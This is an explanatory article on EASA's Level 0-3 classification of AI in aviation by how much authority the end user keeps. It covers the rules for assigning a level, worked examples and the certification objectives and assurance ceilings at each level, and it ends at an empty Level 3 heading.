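# EASA's Level 1, 2 and 3 classification of AI applications in aviation

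## What are EASA's AI levels, and where did they come from?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Its work also covers air traffic management, maintenance, crew training and aerodromes. Since 2020 the agency has sorted artificial intelligence in aviation into numbered levels, according to how the AI shares authority with the person EASA calls the end user, typically a pilot or an air traffic controller. At Level 1 the AI assists the end user, who makes the decisions. At Level 2 it can decide and act while the end user watches and can step in. At Level 3 it decides and acts under distant supervision or none.

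Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, from March 2024, contains the most detailed finalized definitions of the levels. The Concept Paper is non-binding guidance, which EASA publishes in stages ahead of formal rules so that companies can see what the agency is likely to ask of them. A system's level and the harm its failure could do together determine how much evidence EASA expects before approving the system.

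### Why learned software is hard to certify

Aviation authorities do not normally put a failure probability on software because, as EASA explains in Issue 02, only hardware counts as failing at random. For software, they rely on "development assurance", a disciplined way of working that makes serious design errors unlikely. Engineers write down what the system must do, divide that into requirements for each part, write code to meet the requirements and then verify the result. An inspector can trace a piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

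Machine learning breaks this chain in the middle. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes the rules it uses to recognise a runway. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) traces the difficulty to the data. Because the model's behaviour comes from its data sets, engineers struggle to link that behaviour to higher-level requirements, or to show that the data are complete and correct. At the top of the chain, a company can still write down what the whole system must achieve, and at the bottom, engineers can still put the finished model onto hardware and check that they did so faithfully.

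A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so its behaviour is not random. Problems arise with untested inputs, where the output depends on how the new input relates to the training data. Variations too small for a human to notice can also change the result. EASA therefore prefers the term "unpredictability".

Its proposed remedy is called "learning assurance". Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) quotes an early draft of the guidance as saying that the assurance effort should shift towards the correctness and representativeness of the data, and towards showing that a model trained on samples also performs well on unseen operational data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a continuing mismatch between the iterative, data-driven way engineers build these models and the document-heavy, phase-by-phase process in standards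 such as DO-178C, which governs airborne software. The paper also reports successes, including a system that classifies runway signs, but only up to the middle of the five-step scale that ranks airborne functions by the harm their failure could cause.

The levels concern the person working with the model and whether that person is in a position to catch a mistake, unlike learning assurance, which concerns how a company built the model.

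### Four functions and four kinds of oversight

EASA drew its definitions from a 2000 human-factors paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which models how people interact with automation. The paper matches four stages of human information processing with functions that a machine could take over. Information acquisition means sensing and registering data. Information analysis covers working memory and inference. Decision-making means choosing among alternatives, and action implementation means carrying out the choice. For a pilot facing a storm at the destination, these would be picking up the weather radar returns, working out that the storm will arrive before the aircraft, choosing another airport and flying there. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a machine may do all of the sensing but leave the decision to the pilot.

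HARVIS, a research project that published its version in 2019, added a distinction between automation that supports a human in performing a function and automation that performs the function by itself. EASA kept this distinction but found the automatic side too coarse, because it did not separate a Level 2 system from a Level 3 one. The agency therefore divided automatic functions by what the end user can still do about them:

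- *Directed*: the end user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- *Supervised*: the end user can still monitor actively and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions in "relative independence", and both sides keep a shared picture of the situation.
- *Safeguarded*: the end user oversees the operation and, upon an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it.
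- *Non-supervised*: no end user takes part, so nobody can override anything.

These terms rely on a definition of authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The end user has full authority in directed operation, partial authority in supervised operation, and limited authority, upon alerting, in safeguarded operation. For non-supervised operation, EASA lists the end user's authority as "not applicable".

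### The six sub-levels

Combining the functions with the kinds of oversight gives the six classes in the table below. Most of the examples come from EASA's Issue 02, and the one for 3B comes from the Roadmap. The example for 1A is HaGen, a tool that uses a large language model to draft hazard scenarios for safety analysts from past incident reports. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) places it at that level because an expert reviews every scenario before it enters any document that bears on certification. This classification comes from the tool's developers, not EASA.

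| Level | Function given to the system | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Support to information acquisition and analysis | Full | A tool drafts hazard scenarios for a safety analyst to review |
| 1B, human assistance | Support to decision-making | Full | A system suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full | An automatic landing system continues or goes around at decision height, and the pilot can overrule it |
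| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot shares tasks with the pilot of an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | An operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable | A drone loses its control link and carries on alone |

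Level 1A covers more than the word "augmentation" suggests, including prediction. A model that forecasts where an aircraft will be in ten minutes can still be Level 1A. A system moves to Level 1B when it helps the end user choose between courses of action, even if there are only two.

The two halves of Level 2 differ in whose goal the system serves. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the end user reach the user's own goal, and the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. The system reports what it is doing, but the two need little communication and no shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration (2B), the end user and the system pursue a common goal and can redivide the work as they go, so communication is essential. In EASA's example of a descent, the shared goal is to manage the flight profile. The system controls speed with throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot handles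 attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. They might divide the work differently later in the same flight.

EASA separates an "allocation scheme" from an "allocation pattern". The scheme is the whole set of tasks that could go to either the human or the AI system, and it stays fixed at both 2A and 2B. The pattern is who holds which task at a given moment. For example, a system in charge of altitude might manage only speed during the cruise, but also control flaps, thrust and attitude during the initial climb. These are two patterns within one scheme. At 2A the designers set the patterns beforehand, while at 2B the patterns change in operation. EASA also concedes that an AI system has only a "situation representation", not situation awareness of its own, but keeps the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

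EASA holds that Levels 1 and 2 leave accountability as it is today, because the end user oversees the operation throughout and is accountable for it. At Level 3 the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, and in Issue 02 EASA left the consequences for accountability to later guidance. Its division of Level 3 was also provisional, based only on whether an end user is present (3A) or absent (3B). In the 2023 Roadmap, EASA had instead described 3B as decisions that a human cannot override, and expected to divide Level 3 again once truly autonomous products became foreseeable.

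### From Roadmap 1.0 to Proposed Issue 03

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018, and its work led to Roadmap 1.0 in February 2020, which introduced the three levels. EASA said the levels follow "prognostics from industry". Most companies planned to begin with assisting functions, then move on to closer teamwork between human and machine, and finally seek more autonomy for the machine. EASA made each of these stages a level.

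The number and order of the levels therefore reflect a forecast of what companies would bring for approval, not a finding about where danger increases. EASA uses the human-factors model to draw the boundaries between the levels. By 2023 it had added dates to the forecast, mainly for airliners and air traffic management. It expected Level 1 from about 2025, Level 2 between 2025 and 2035, and Level 3 gradually between 2035 and 2050, with full autonomy probably later still. It called the Level 2 date a prediction, not a target, and noted that drone makers were pushing to reach the last step sooner.

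The guidance has followed the same sequence. Issue 01 of the Concept Paper, published in December 2021, covered only Level 1, which EASA described as a baseline to refine for the other two levels. In April 2022 the agency published its first special condition for machine learning, a set of requirements for products that existing rules do not adequately cover, and by the following year Level 1 systems for light aircraft were going through certification. A draft of Issue 02 went out for comment in February 2023, and Roadmap 2.0 followed in May. The final Issue 02 appeared on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. It added guidance for Level 2, which it split into 2A and 2B. It covered only models that learn from prepared data sets and are frozen once approved, not those that keep learning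 in service.

EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal is to adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

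EASA (2026) then released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. It is the last Concept Paper that EASA planned under Roadmap 2.0.

Issue 03 appears still to be a draft. On 5 December 2026 EASA was offering it online as "Proposed Issue 3" and did not mention a final version. This is weak evidence on its own, because the corresponding page for the draft of Issue 02 stayed up after the final text came out. But no announcement of a final Issue 03 has been found either, and Issue 02 took thirteen months to go from draft to final text. At a similar pace, the final Issue 03 would come out in the summer of 2027.

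### Level 0 and the new name for Level 2

By September 2026, EASA had four levels. EASA (2026) set them out in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur, documented by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The new level, Level 0 or "non-decisional information automation", covers AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user and without any link to decision-making. Such a system had no obvious place in Issue 02, because even the lowest class there, 1A, concerns information that reaches an end user.

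In the same paper, EASA attributes all four levels to "the Roadmap", but the classification figure in version 2.0 of the published Roadmap runs only from Level 1 to Level 3. Ten months later, in Issue 02, EASA again wrote that the Roadmap has three levels.

Level 0 can be traced back as far as Proposed Issue 03. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post from the day after the draft's release, summarises the draft's opening chapters and lists four levels. By that account, Levels 0 and 1 differ only in whether an end user deals directly with the AI. This evidence is second-hand, and Level 0 may already have been in NPA 2025-07, seven months earlier. EASA did not hint at Level 0 when it launched the NPA. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the aim as preparing for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which corresponds to Levels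 1 and 2, though a short announcement could easily omit the lowest level.

That quotation also helps date the second change, a narrowing of the term "human-AI teaming". Issue 02 used it for all of Level 2, and EASA was still using the phrase in November 2025. By June 2026 the agency had switched to "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", even when describing Issue 02 retrospectively, and in the September paper Level 2 is "cooperation or collaboration". According to the blog post, the draft of Issue 03 keeps "teaming" only for 2B. The narrower use fits the definitions better, because a 2A system follows a fixed division of tasks, works towards someone else's goal and doesn't need a shared view of the situation.

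## How is a particular system assigned to a level?

The company seeking approval, which EASA calls the applicant, proposes the level and has to justify it. This is objective CL-01 in Issue 02, where an objective is something the applicant should do or show. Under the six objectives that come first, CO-01 to CO-06, the applicant should describe the system in enough detail that the level mostly follows from the description.

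### Describing the system

Under CO-01, the applicant first lists everyone who will work with the system in operation, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed training. It also states whether each person cooperates with the system, collaborates with it or does neither. Cooperation is Level 2A and collaboration is Level 2B, so the applicant has to form a view on the level at this first step.

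CO-02 adds each person's goals and "high-level tasks". A high-level task is a group of tasks that serves a goal, described at the highest level at which the human and the system interact. In EASA's example, descending the aircraft is a high-level task, while operating the airbrakes is only a task.

Under CO-03, the applicant decides what counts as "the system", which depends on the field. For airborne equipment, a system is a set of related items arranged to perform a function. In air traffic management, EU law also counts procedures and people as part of the functional system.

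The applicant then writes a concept of operations (CO-04), which describes how people will use the system. It contains scenarios, the division of tasks, known risks and the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as weather and geography. The scenarios should include some in which the AI performs badly. The applicant also records how it took end users' views into account (CO-05). Finally, it breaks the system's functions down until each one belongs to a particular piece of hardware or software (CO-06). This shows which pieces contain a machine-learning model.

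### The rules for choosing a level

Only the system that contains machine learning gets a level. The applicant leaves out tasks that the human performs alone and tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning.

EASA also tells applicants to classify a system by its high-level task rather than split it into small functions, because end users aren't meant to oversee every function. One of EASA's examples is a camera system that guides pilots to a runway. The system switches off its output when the image is too unlike its training data or its uncertainty is too high. Nobody approves that step, so on its own it might look like a Level 3 decision, but the system only displays guidance to the pilot.

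If several levels apply, the system is classified at the highest one it can reach with its full capability. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

A system's level is fixed under EASA's scheme, whereas many other schemes for describing automation let the level change with the phase of flight or after a failure. A system that only displays information during cruise and then flies the approach automatically would be Level 2 throughout. EASA wants one consistent reference for all fields of aviation, which it can use to decide how much to ask of the applicant.

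The ban on slicing tends to lower a system's level, while the other rules tend to raise it. The level therefore depends heavily on how the applicant words its high-level tasks, so EASA has an interest in reading that list closely.

### The tests at each boundary

A system is Level 1B rather than 1A if it supports the end user's choice among courses of action, even if it shows only some of the options. Developers can easily justify a level without applying this test. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios*, the paper on the HaGen tool, justifies Level 1A on the grounds that experts review every output and the model makes no decisions. Both points would also be true of a 1B system. The better argument for 1A is that the tool widens the range of hazards an analyst considers.

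A system is 2A rather than 1B if it decides or acts automatically. EASA's automatic landing system is 2A because it decides automatically whether to land or go around, even though the pilot can overrule it.

To distinguish Level 2B from Level 2A, EASA looks for partial authority to make decisions, situation awareness shared with the user, and the ability to reallocate tasks in real time. One of EASA's Level 2B examples is a virtual co-pilot that can discuss a change of plan with the pilot in ordinary language.

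A system can be 2A even if its allocation pattern, the set of tasks assigned to it at a given moment, changes. In EASA's altitude example, the system has more tasks in the initial climb than in the cruise. It is 2A if the designers decided in advance that it would control the flaps during the climb, and 2B if the pilot and the system can work out a new division of tasks during the climb. In both cases, each task is assigned to only one of them at a time.

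Whether a system is 2B or 3A depends on how far the end user can intervene. EASA calls the ability to intervene in every decision or action a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2. At 3A, the user can intervene only where safety requires it. The user's physical distance is a less reliable guide. EASA describes 3A as remote monitoring in its overview of the levels, but in its boundary test it mentions that an end user with limited oversight could be a pilot in the cockpit.

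Issue 02 distinguishes Level 3A from Level 3B only by whether an end user is present. EASA kept to this in June 2026, when it described Level 3 operations as ones in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present". Proposed Issue 03 may complicate this distinction. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a watchful human. Such a system could then oversee a flight that has no end user.

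### One function at every level

In EASA's example of a 1B system, a controller tells a crew by radio to change frequency. The system recognises the new frequency in the controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before tuning the radio. EASA expects this to help when the audio is poor. The list below shows how the same job could move up the scale. Only the 1B entry is EASA's, and the others are illustrations.

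- *1A*: The system displays the controller's words as text. The pilot finds the frequency and tunes the radio.
- *1B*: The system suggests a frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends.
- *2A*: The system tunes the radio and informs the pilot, who can retune it at any moment.
- *2B*: The pilot and the system share the job of staying in contact with controllers. When a technical fault takes up the pilot's attention, they agree that the system will handle the radio for a while.
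- *3A*: An operator on the ground looks after several drones, which change frequency by themselves. The operator steps in when an alert warns that one has lost contact.
- *3B*: A drone changes frequency with no end user involved.

EASA's breakdown of the real example fits the first two entries. It lists speech recognition under 1A and the suggestion under 1B, so the tool as a whole is 1B.

### When the pilot decides and the machine acts

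The list leaves out a version between 1B and 2A, in which the pilot accepts the suggested frequency and the system then enters it into the avionics automatically. EASA allows for this version in its example and keeps it at 1B, adding only that the manual and automatic versions need "a different level of assessment".

This is hard to reconcile with other parts of Issue 02. EASA writes in its overview of the levels that the end user implements all actions at Level 1. In a note to CL-01, it writes that a Level 1 system may act automatically and that this does not affect the level. Yet when EASA explains the boundary between 1B and 2A, it places a system at 2A if the system automatically carries out a course of action that the end user has chosen. Its example is an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach.

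EASA classifies a radio tool as Level 1B and an approach assistant as Level 2A, even though in both cases the pilot makes the decision and the system carries it out. The pilot accepts a frequency in the first case and orders an approach configuration in the second.

The difference may be one of scale. Tuning a radio is a single step that the pilot has just approved. Configuring an aircraft takes several steps, and the system may have to choose when to take each one. On this reading, a system that carries out a human decision stays at Level 1 as long as it has no further choices to make. EASA's phrase "course of actions" partly supports this, but EASA does not state such a rule, and the rule would still contradict the overview.

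Ordinary avionics might also be what tunes the radio, which would put that step outside the classification. That would not explain the note, which concerns automatic action by the AI-based system itself. Choosing the higher level in case of doubt does not help either, because it would move EASA's own 1B example to 2A.

Later descriptions of the levels support different classifications of the self-tuning radio. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA described Level 2 systems as performing "automatic decisions or actions" under human oversight. Read literally, this would put the radio at Level 2 because it acts automatically. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the boundaries in Proposed Issue 03 as a series of questions about whether a person is directly involved, who makes the decision and how much authority the AI has. Under this description, the radio would stay at Level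 1 because the pilot makes the decision. Both are short summaries, and neither mentions a machine that carries out a human's decision.

Public descriptions of the draft rules in NPA 2025-07 do not settle the question either. EASA's summary covers only the rules' purpose and objectives. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone website 120magl, describes 1B as decision-making support and 2A as "directed automatic decisions", such as autopilot adjustments under supervision. The radio would fit 1B better under that wording, but this is only one website's interpretation and does not define the boundary between the levels. A company with such a tool would benefit from agreeing the level with EASA early, because 2A brings additional objectives.

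### How EASA classed real cases

Annex 2 of Issue 02 applies the guidance to cases from industry and research. EASA used these cases to check that its objectives were practical, and it did not require each one to be complete. Some are straightforward to classify, but the rules are harder to apply to others.

*Trajectory prediction (1A).* The manager of Europe's air traffic network calculates each flight's expected path in three dimensions and time, roughly 300 million times on a normal day with 30,000 flights. A neural network replaces the software that estimates how fast an aircraft will climb or descend. EASA accepts the 1A classification because the network only makes the prediction more precise and does not suggest any action. Humans or other machines make the decisions several steps after the prediction.

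Systems with the same kind of output can be assigned to different levels. In the same table, EASA puts another trajectory prediction, part of a tool for spacing aircraft, at 1B. The climb-rate network might also get a different level today. It passes its estimates to other software, not directly to a dispatcher or controller, so it could fall under the new Level 0 if EASA considers it remote enough from the later decisions to have no link to decision-making.

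*Visual landing guidance (1A).* Daedalean's system, which can switch off its own output, uses a forward-looking camera to find runways in daylight and good visibility. Once the pilot selects a runway, or the system takes one from the flight plan, the system shows how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. It is intended for pilots of light aircraft. EASA classifies it as 1A because it provides advisory information "without any suggestion for action or decision-making". If a company connected it to an autopilot, EASA would expect a new classification, probably Level 2 or even higher.

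But the system's listed functions include a signal that the pilot should abort the landing. This seems to support a choice between two courses of action, which is EASA's test for 1B. The agency does not discuss the signal when it justifies the level. Perhaps it attributes the signal to conventional monitoring software, or considers the function too small to classify separately. Without such an explanation, 1B seems the better fit.

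Proxima, a Level 2B example, is an imaginary virtual co-pilot for large airliners flown by a single pilot. EASA's scientific advisers invented it because the agency had no compelling Level 2 case outside research to use as a reference. In the scenario, an aircraft is descending towards Frankfurt when its autopilot fails. The pilot flies by hand, while Proxima can take on navigation and radio communication and deal with the failure. It also watches the pilot for signs of overload.

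EASA puts Proxima's gathering and preparation of information at level 1A, its automatic configuration of the aircraft at 2A, and its communication and failure management at 2B. Because a system takes the highest level among its functions, Proxima as a whole is 2B. EASA justifies this by citing the shared goals, the use of natural language and the ability to reallocate tasks, and adds that the pilot can override Proxima's decisions.

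That last condition may not always hold. Proxima can also detect that the pilot is incapacitated and adapt its support. An incapacitated pilot cannot intervene, so if Proxima could carry on alone, its full capability would seem to reach Level 3. EASA does not say how far Proxima's support would go in that case.

*Auto-taxi (2A).* Boeing's experimental system drives an airliner between the gate and the runway. It listens to the ground controller's instructions, repeats them back by radio and plans a route, which the crew confirms. It detects obstacles with lidar, a laser-based sensor, then stops, follows them or goes around them. The crew monitors the system and can disconnect it. The system controls the aircraft, so it cannot be Level 1. It performs a fixed task to help the crew achieve their goal, which matches cooperation, Level 2A.

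The system is hard to classify because it repeats the controller's instructions back over the radio without waiting for the crew's approval. The case study acknowledges that this leaves the crew with only partial authority, as at 2B, but still classifies the system as 2A. It applies the principle that a system belongs at the level it "most closely aligns with" and should not move up because it has one or a few features of a higher level.

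This principle contradicts the instructions for CL-01, under which a system gets the highest level that applies, and the higher level when there is doubt. The case study could have classified auto-taxi as 2A without this principle. EASA's boundary test ties 2B to shared situation awareness and redividing tasks in real time, as well as to some authority over decisions, and auto-taxi does not redivide tasks. Even then, the system would not fit the definition of 2A exactly, because 2A leaves the end user with full authority.

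The reply also may not meet the condition for Level 2 as a whole, that the end user can intervene in every decision or action. According to the case study, the crew can override the system at any point except during the reply. It also says that the crew monitors the exchange with the controller and can correct it if necessary, which may be enough to meet the condition. According to the case study, the applicant and the regulator are expected to discuss each classification individually, so a company could cite auto-taxi to argue for a lower level, while EASA could cite the stricter wording of CL-01.

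## What must an applicant show at each level?

Two scales, the AI level and the assurance level, determine how much work an applicant must do. The assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could do, and the applicant derives it from a safety assessment (SA-01). EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of how critical an application is, and says even a Level 1A system could be safety-critical. One of its 1A examples is a cockpit display that helps pilots detect nearby aircraft. The pilot makes all the decisions, but a display that misses an aircraft could contribute to a collision.

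A higher AI level adds objectives, mostly about how the person and the system work together. Each objective starts to apply at Level 1A, 1B, 2A or 2B and still applies at each higher level up to 2B. The assurance level determines how strictly the applicant has to meet each one. In the strictest cases, EASA expects the applicant to meet an objective "with independence", which normally means that someone other than the developer checks the work. In the least strict cases, the applicant can decide whether to meet the objective.

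Taking the pilot out of a task can still raise both its AI level and its assurance level, because aircraft safety assessments consider whether the crew could cope with a failure. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA wrote that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the "degree of reliance" on the system. It applied the same reasoning to AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that people can rely on it. If staff use the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

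### Objectives that start at Level 1A

EASA requires the full "trustworthiness analysis" at every level. This includes describing and classifying the system, then assessing its safety, information security and ethics.

The safety assessment continues after approval. Before the system enters service, the applicant decides which data to record (SA-02) and sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods (SA-03), so that it can notice if the inputs drift from the conditions assumed during design. For security, the applicant looks for threats specific to machine learning, including threats to the data sets. The ethics objectives include data protection, environmental impact and the risk that end users lose their skills (ET-08). Under ET-02, the applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance", a requirement so absolute that it is hard to see how anyone could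 meet it. EASA was reworking the ethics objectives by November 2025, when Waller presented a plan to move over-reliance into the human-factors guidance and linked the ethics objectives to articles of the EU's AI Act.

Learning assurance also begins at Level 1A, since EASA introduced it in guidance that covered only Level 1. The applicant first defines the operational design domain, a set of parameters that describe the conditions in which the model has to work. For a runway camera, these might include light, visibility and the type of runway surface. The applicant then collects data that cover those conditions and divides them into three sets, two for use during training and one for testing the trained model.

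After training, the applicant measures the model's performance on the test set and checks that it remains stable across the whole domain and robust in adverse conditions. Engineers then convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's or control centre's hardware. The conversion can change the model's behaviour, so the applicant repeats the tests on the converted version.

Under LM-04, one of the harder objectives, the applicant provides "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. A good test result alone is weaker evidence, because it covers only the cases in the test set.

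EASA sets these objectives without prescribing how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the choice of tools and processes as an open question and proposes its own set. Its framework starts with the concept of operations and works down to the model's operating conditions. EASA sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on methods for testing generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

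Issue 02 also contains objectives for monitoring the finished system. The system should indicate how confident it is in an output (EXP-04) and check that its inputs are within the conditions for which the applicant has shown good performance (EXP-05). It should also record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what it did and how the end user interacted with it (EXP-09). On an aircraft, this requires memory that can survive a crash.

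When an applicant cannot open the "black box" far enough to satisfy all the objectives, it has to judge whether the remaining risk calls for a separate layer of protection (SRM-01) and, if so, provide one (SRM-02).

### What Levels 1B, 2A and 2B add

At Level 1A, EASA asks for no human-factors work beyond existing guidance on interface design, because the end user's job hardly changes. For airliner cockpits, that guidance is CS 25.1302, a certification specification that aims to prevent crew errors and help crews manage the ones that still occur. Air traffic management has no equivalent, so its Level 1A requirements are less firm. EASA acknowledges that the EU regulation for that field does not require human-factors work in equipment design, and refers applicants to methods from European research programmes instead.

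**Level 1B** adds explanations for the end user, who now has to decide whether to follow a suggestion. For an assistant that recommends a diversion airport, one of EASA's examples, the applicant identifies which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10) and makes the explanations clear (EXP-11). The explanations should also contain what the pilot needs to judge the recommendation (EXP-12), such as the source of the weather data or the trade-off between cost and risk.

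The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system (EXP-13). If the system allows customisation, users should be able to adjust the detail (EXP-14). The applicant decides when explanations appear (EXP-15) and lets users ask for more (EXP-16). EASA expects compromises, because a long explanation takes attention that a pilot may not have in an emergency.

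Finally, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid (EXP-17). This may be the hardest of the eight objectives to meet, because an explanation can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its result. Issue 02 suggests ways to meet most of these objectives, but none for EXP-17.

**Level 2A** adds objectives for a system that acts. The end user needs feedback early enough to veto a decision. EASA's model is the "two man rule" in today's cockpits and control rooms, where a second person cross-checks certain actions before they happen. Under HF-04, the system should be able to request such a check when procedures call for one. The explanations from Level 1B also become more urgent. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because lowered gear changes how the aircraft performs.

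EASA wrote further objectives for all of Level 2 on preventing and detecting user errors, diagnosing failures and helping the user fix them. Others apply only if the system communicates through speech or gestures. A system that converses in ordinary language should be able to notice when the user has misunderstood it (HF-11), and the user should be able to turn off speech and use another interface (HF-21).

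**Level 2B** requires much more of the system, because it and the user can renegotiate their tasks. The applicant should design the system to support shared situation awareness (HF-03), and it should be able to revise its assessment of the situation when the user asks. In complex situations, it should identify a poor strategy and propose a better one, with arguments for it (HF-05). When time is short, it should detect poor decisions by the user (HF-07), perhaps using signs of stress in the user's voice. If the user rejects a proposal, the system has to process the rejection and act on it. The human therefore keeps the final decision, as Level 2 requires, but can reject a well-founded warning.

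Under HF-09, the system should be able to change the division of tasks during operation or accept a change from the user. A pilot might hand over radio communication for the rest of the flight or ask the system to run a single check while the pilot is talking to a controller. An applicant therefore has to test many more combinations of tasks than at Level 2A.

In March 2024, EASA acknowledged that the technology might not yet be able to meet some of EASA's objectives, and it expected Level 2B to need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. AI has since become much better at both, but applicants must still show that their systems stay reliable throughout the declared operating conditions.

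### The initial ceilings

EASA also limits how critical a machine-learning component may be, whatever its AI level. Aircraft components have a development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have minor effects, and E, where it would have no effect on safety. Software for air traffic management has a software assurance level (SWAL), where 1 is the most demanding. The table below shows how EASA aligns the two scales and what it initially accepts. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

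| Aircraft | Air traffic management | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL A | SWAL 1 | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| DAL B | No equivalent | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| DAL C | SWAL 2 | Accepted for aircraft only | Not accepted |
| No equivalent | SWAL 3 | Accepted | Not accepted |
| DAL D | SWAL 4 | Accepted | Accepted |

EASA says it set the ceilings because it has little operational experience with its guidance and does not yet have accepted ways of meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest assurance levels. The methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature, particularly for generalisation bounds. The limit for aircraft matches *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, whose successful examples also went no higher than the middle of the scale. EASA does not explain why it accepts DAL C but excludes SWAL 2, which is in the same row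 of its table.

In conventional engineering, a company can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level if another part of the design protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this for items inside the "AI/ML constituent", the group of hardware and software that contains the model and its conventional pre- and post-processing. An applicant therefore cannot lower a model's assurance level to meet the ceiling just by adding conventional checks within that group.

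The assurance-level ceilings could be a greater obstacle than the AI level for ambitious products. A virtual co-pilot like Proxima, which manages failures for a single pilot, might well need an assurance level above DAL C. In that case, EASA would not initially accept it, however well it worked with the pilot.

EASA said it would revisit these limits once it had more experience. Its public summaries of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 do not mention the limits, and its September 2026 paper does not mention a change, so there is no confirmation that EASA has relaxed them.

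### Existing rules and the first projects

For the certification of aircraft and equipment, EASA expected Levels 1A, 1B and 2A to fit within the existing EU rules, though applicants would need new ways of showing that they comply. At Level 2B, the end user gives up part of their authority, so EASA expected new general guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications.

The forecast was different for other fields. In flight operations, some 2A applications might already require changes to specific provisions, and 2B would require at least a revision of the rules on operating procedures and aircrew. An airline could therefore have a certified 2B system on board before the rules allowed its crews to use it as intended. In maintenance, Level 2 could be awkward because a human has to sign off the work, including work done by the system.

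The first projects depend on special conditions, which fill gaps in the existing rules. EASA and the applicant can also use Certification Review Items, documents that set out how they will handle a particular issue in one project. EASA has confirmed that it is already applying its first two Concept Papers to certification projects through special conditions, without naming the projects.

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). It is unclear whether EASA certified one. Its September 2026 summary of its recent AI work lists guidance, draft rules and research, but no certified product. This is only weak evidence that none was certified, because such a list might not include certifications.

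Some well-known projects are at an earlier stage. The agenda for a conference held by EASA (2025) lists Boeing's auto-taxi system and a Lufthansa Group assistant that uses a large language model for troubleshooting. Both were investigations under "innovation partnership contracts", which let companies explore new technology with the agency but are not approvals.

### From guidance to rules

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2, including requirements on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules on AI must take these requirements into account. This lets EASA build them into the certification process that companies already use.

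EASA is doing this under rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, the work has four parts:

- a general framework that responds to the AI Act
- acceptable ways of complying with it, and guidance
- changes to the rules for the fields of aviation that Article 108 covers
- changes for other fields, such as aerodromes

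The terms of reference base the whole task on Issue 02, which covers only Levels 1 and 2. NPA 2025-07 is the first step, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory affairs team at the flight-training company CAE explains that the NPA sets high-level requirements that do not depend on a particular technology. The NPA does not amend the existing rules for each field.

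EASA planned to do that in a second NPA in 2026. The terms of reference list more than a dozen regulations that EASA intends to amend, on subjects from aircrew licensing to drones. They include the rules on flight operations and aircrew that EASA expected to revise for Level 2B. By September 2026, the second NPA had apparently not come out. EASA's conference paper that month listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 as recent work, but no second proposal. Until it appears, a 2B applicant has draft requirements for the system but no draft of the accompanying operating rules.

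### Level 3

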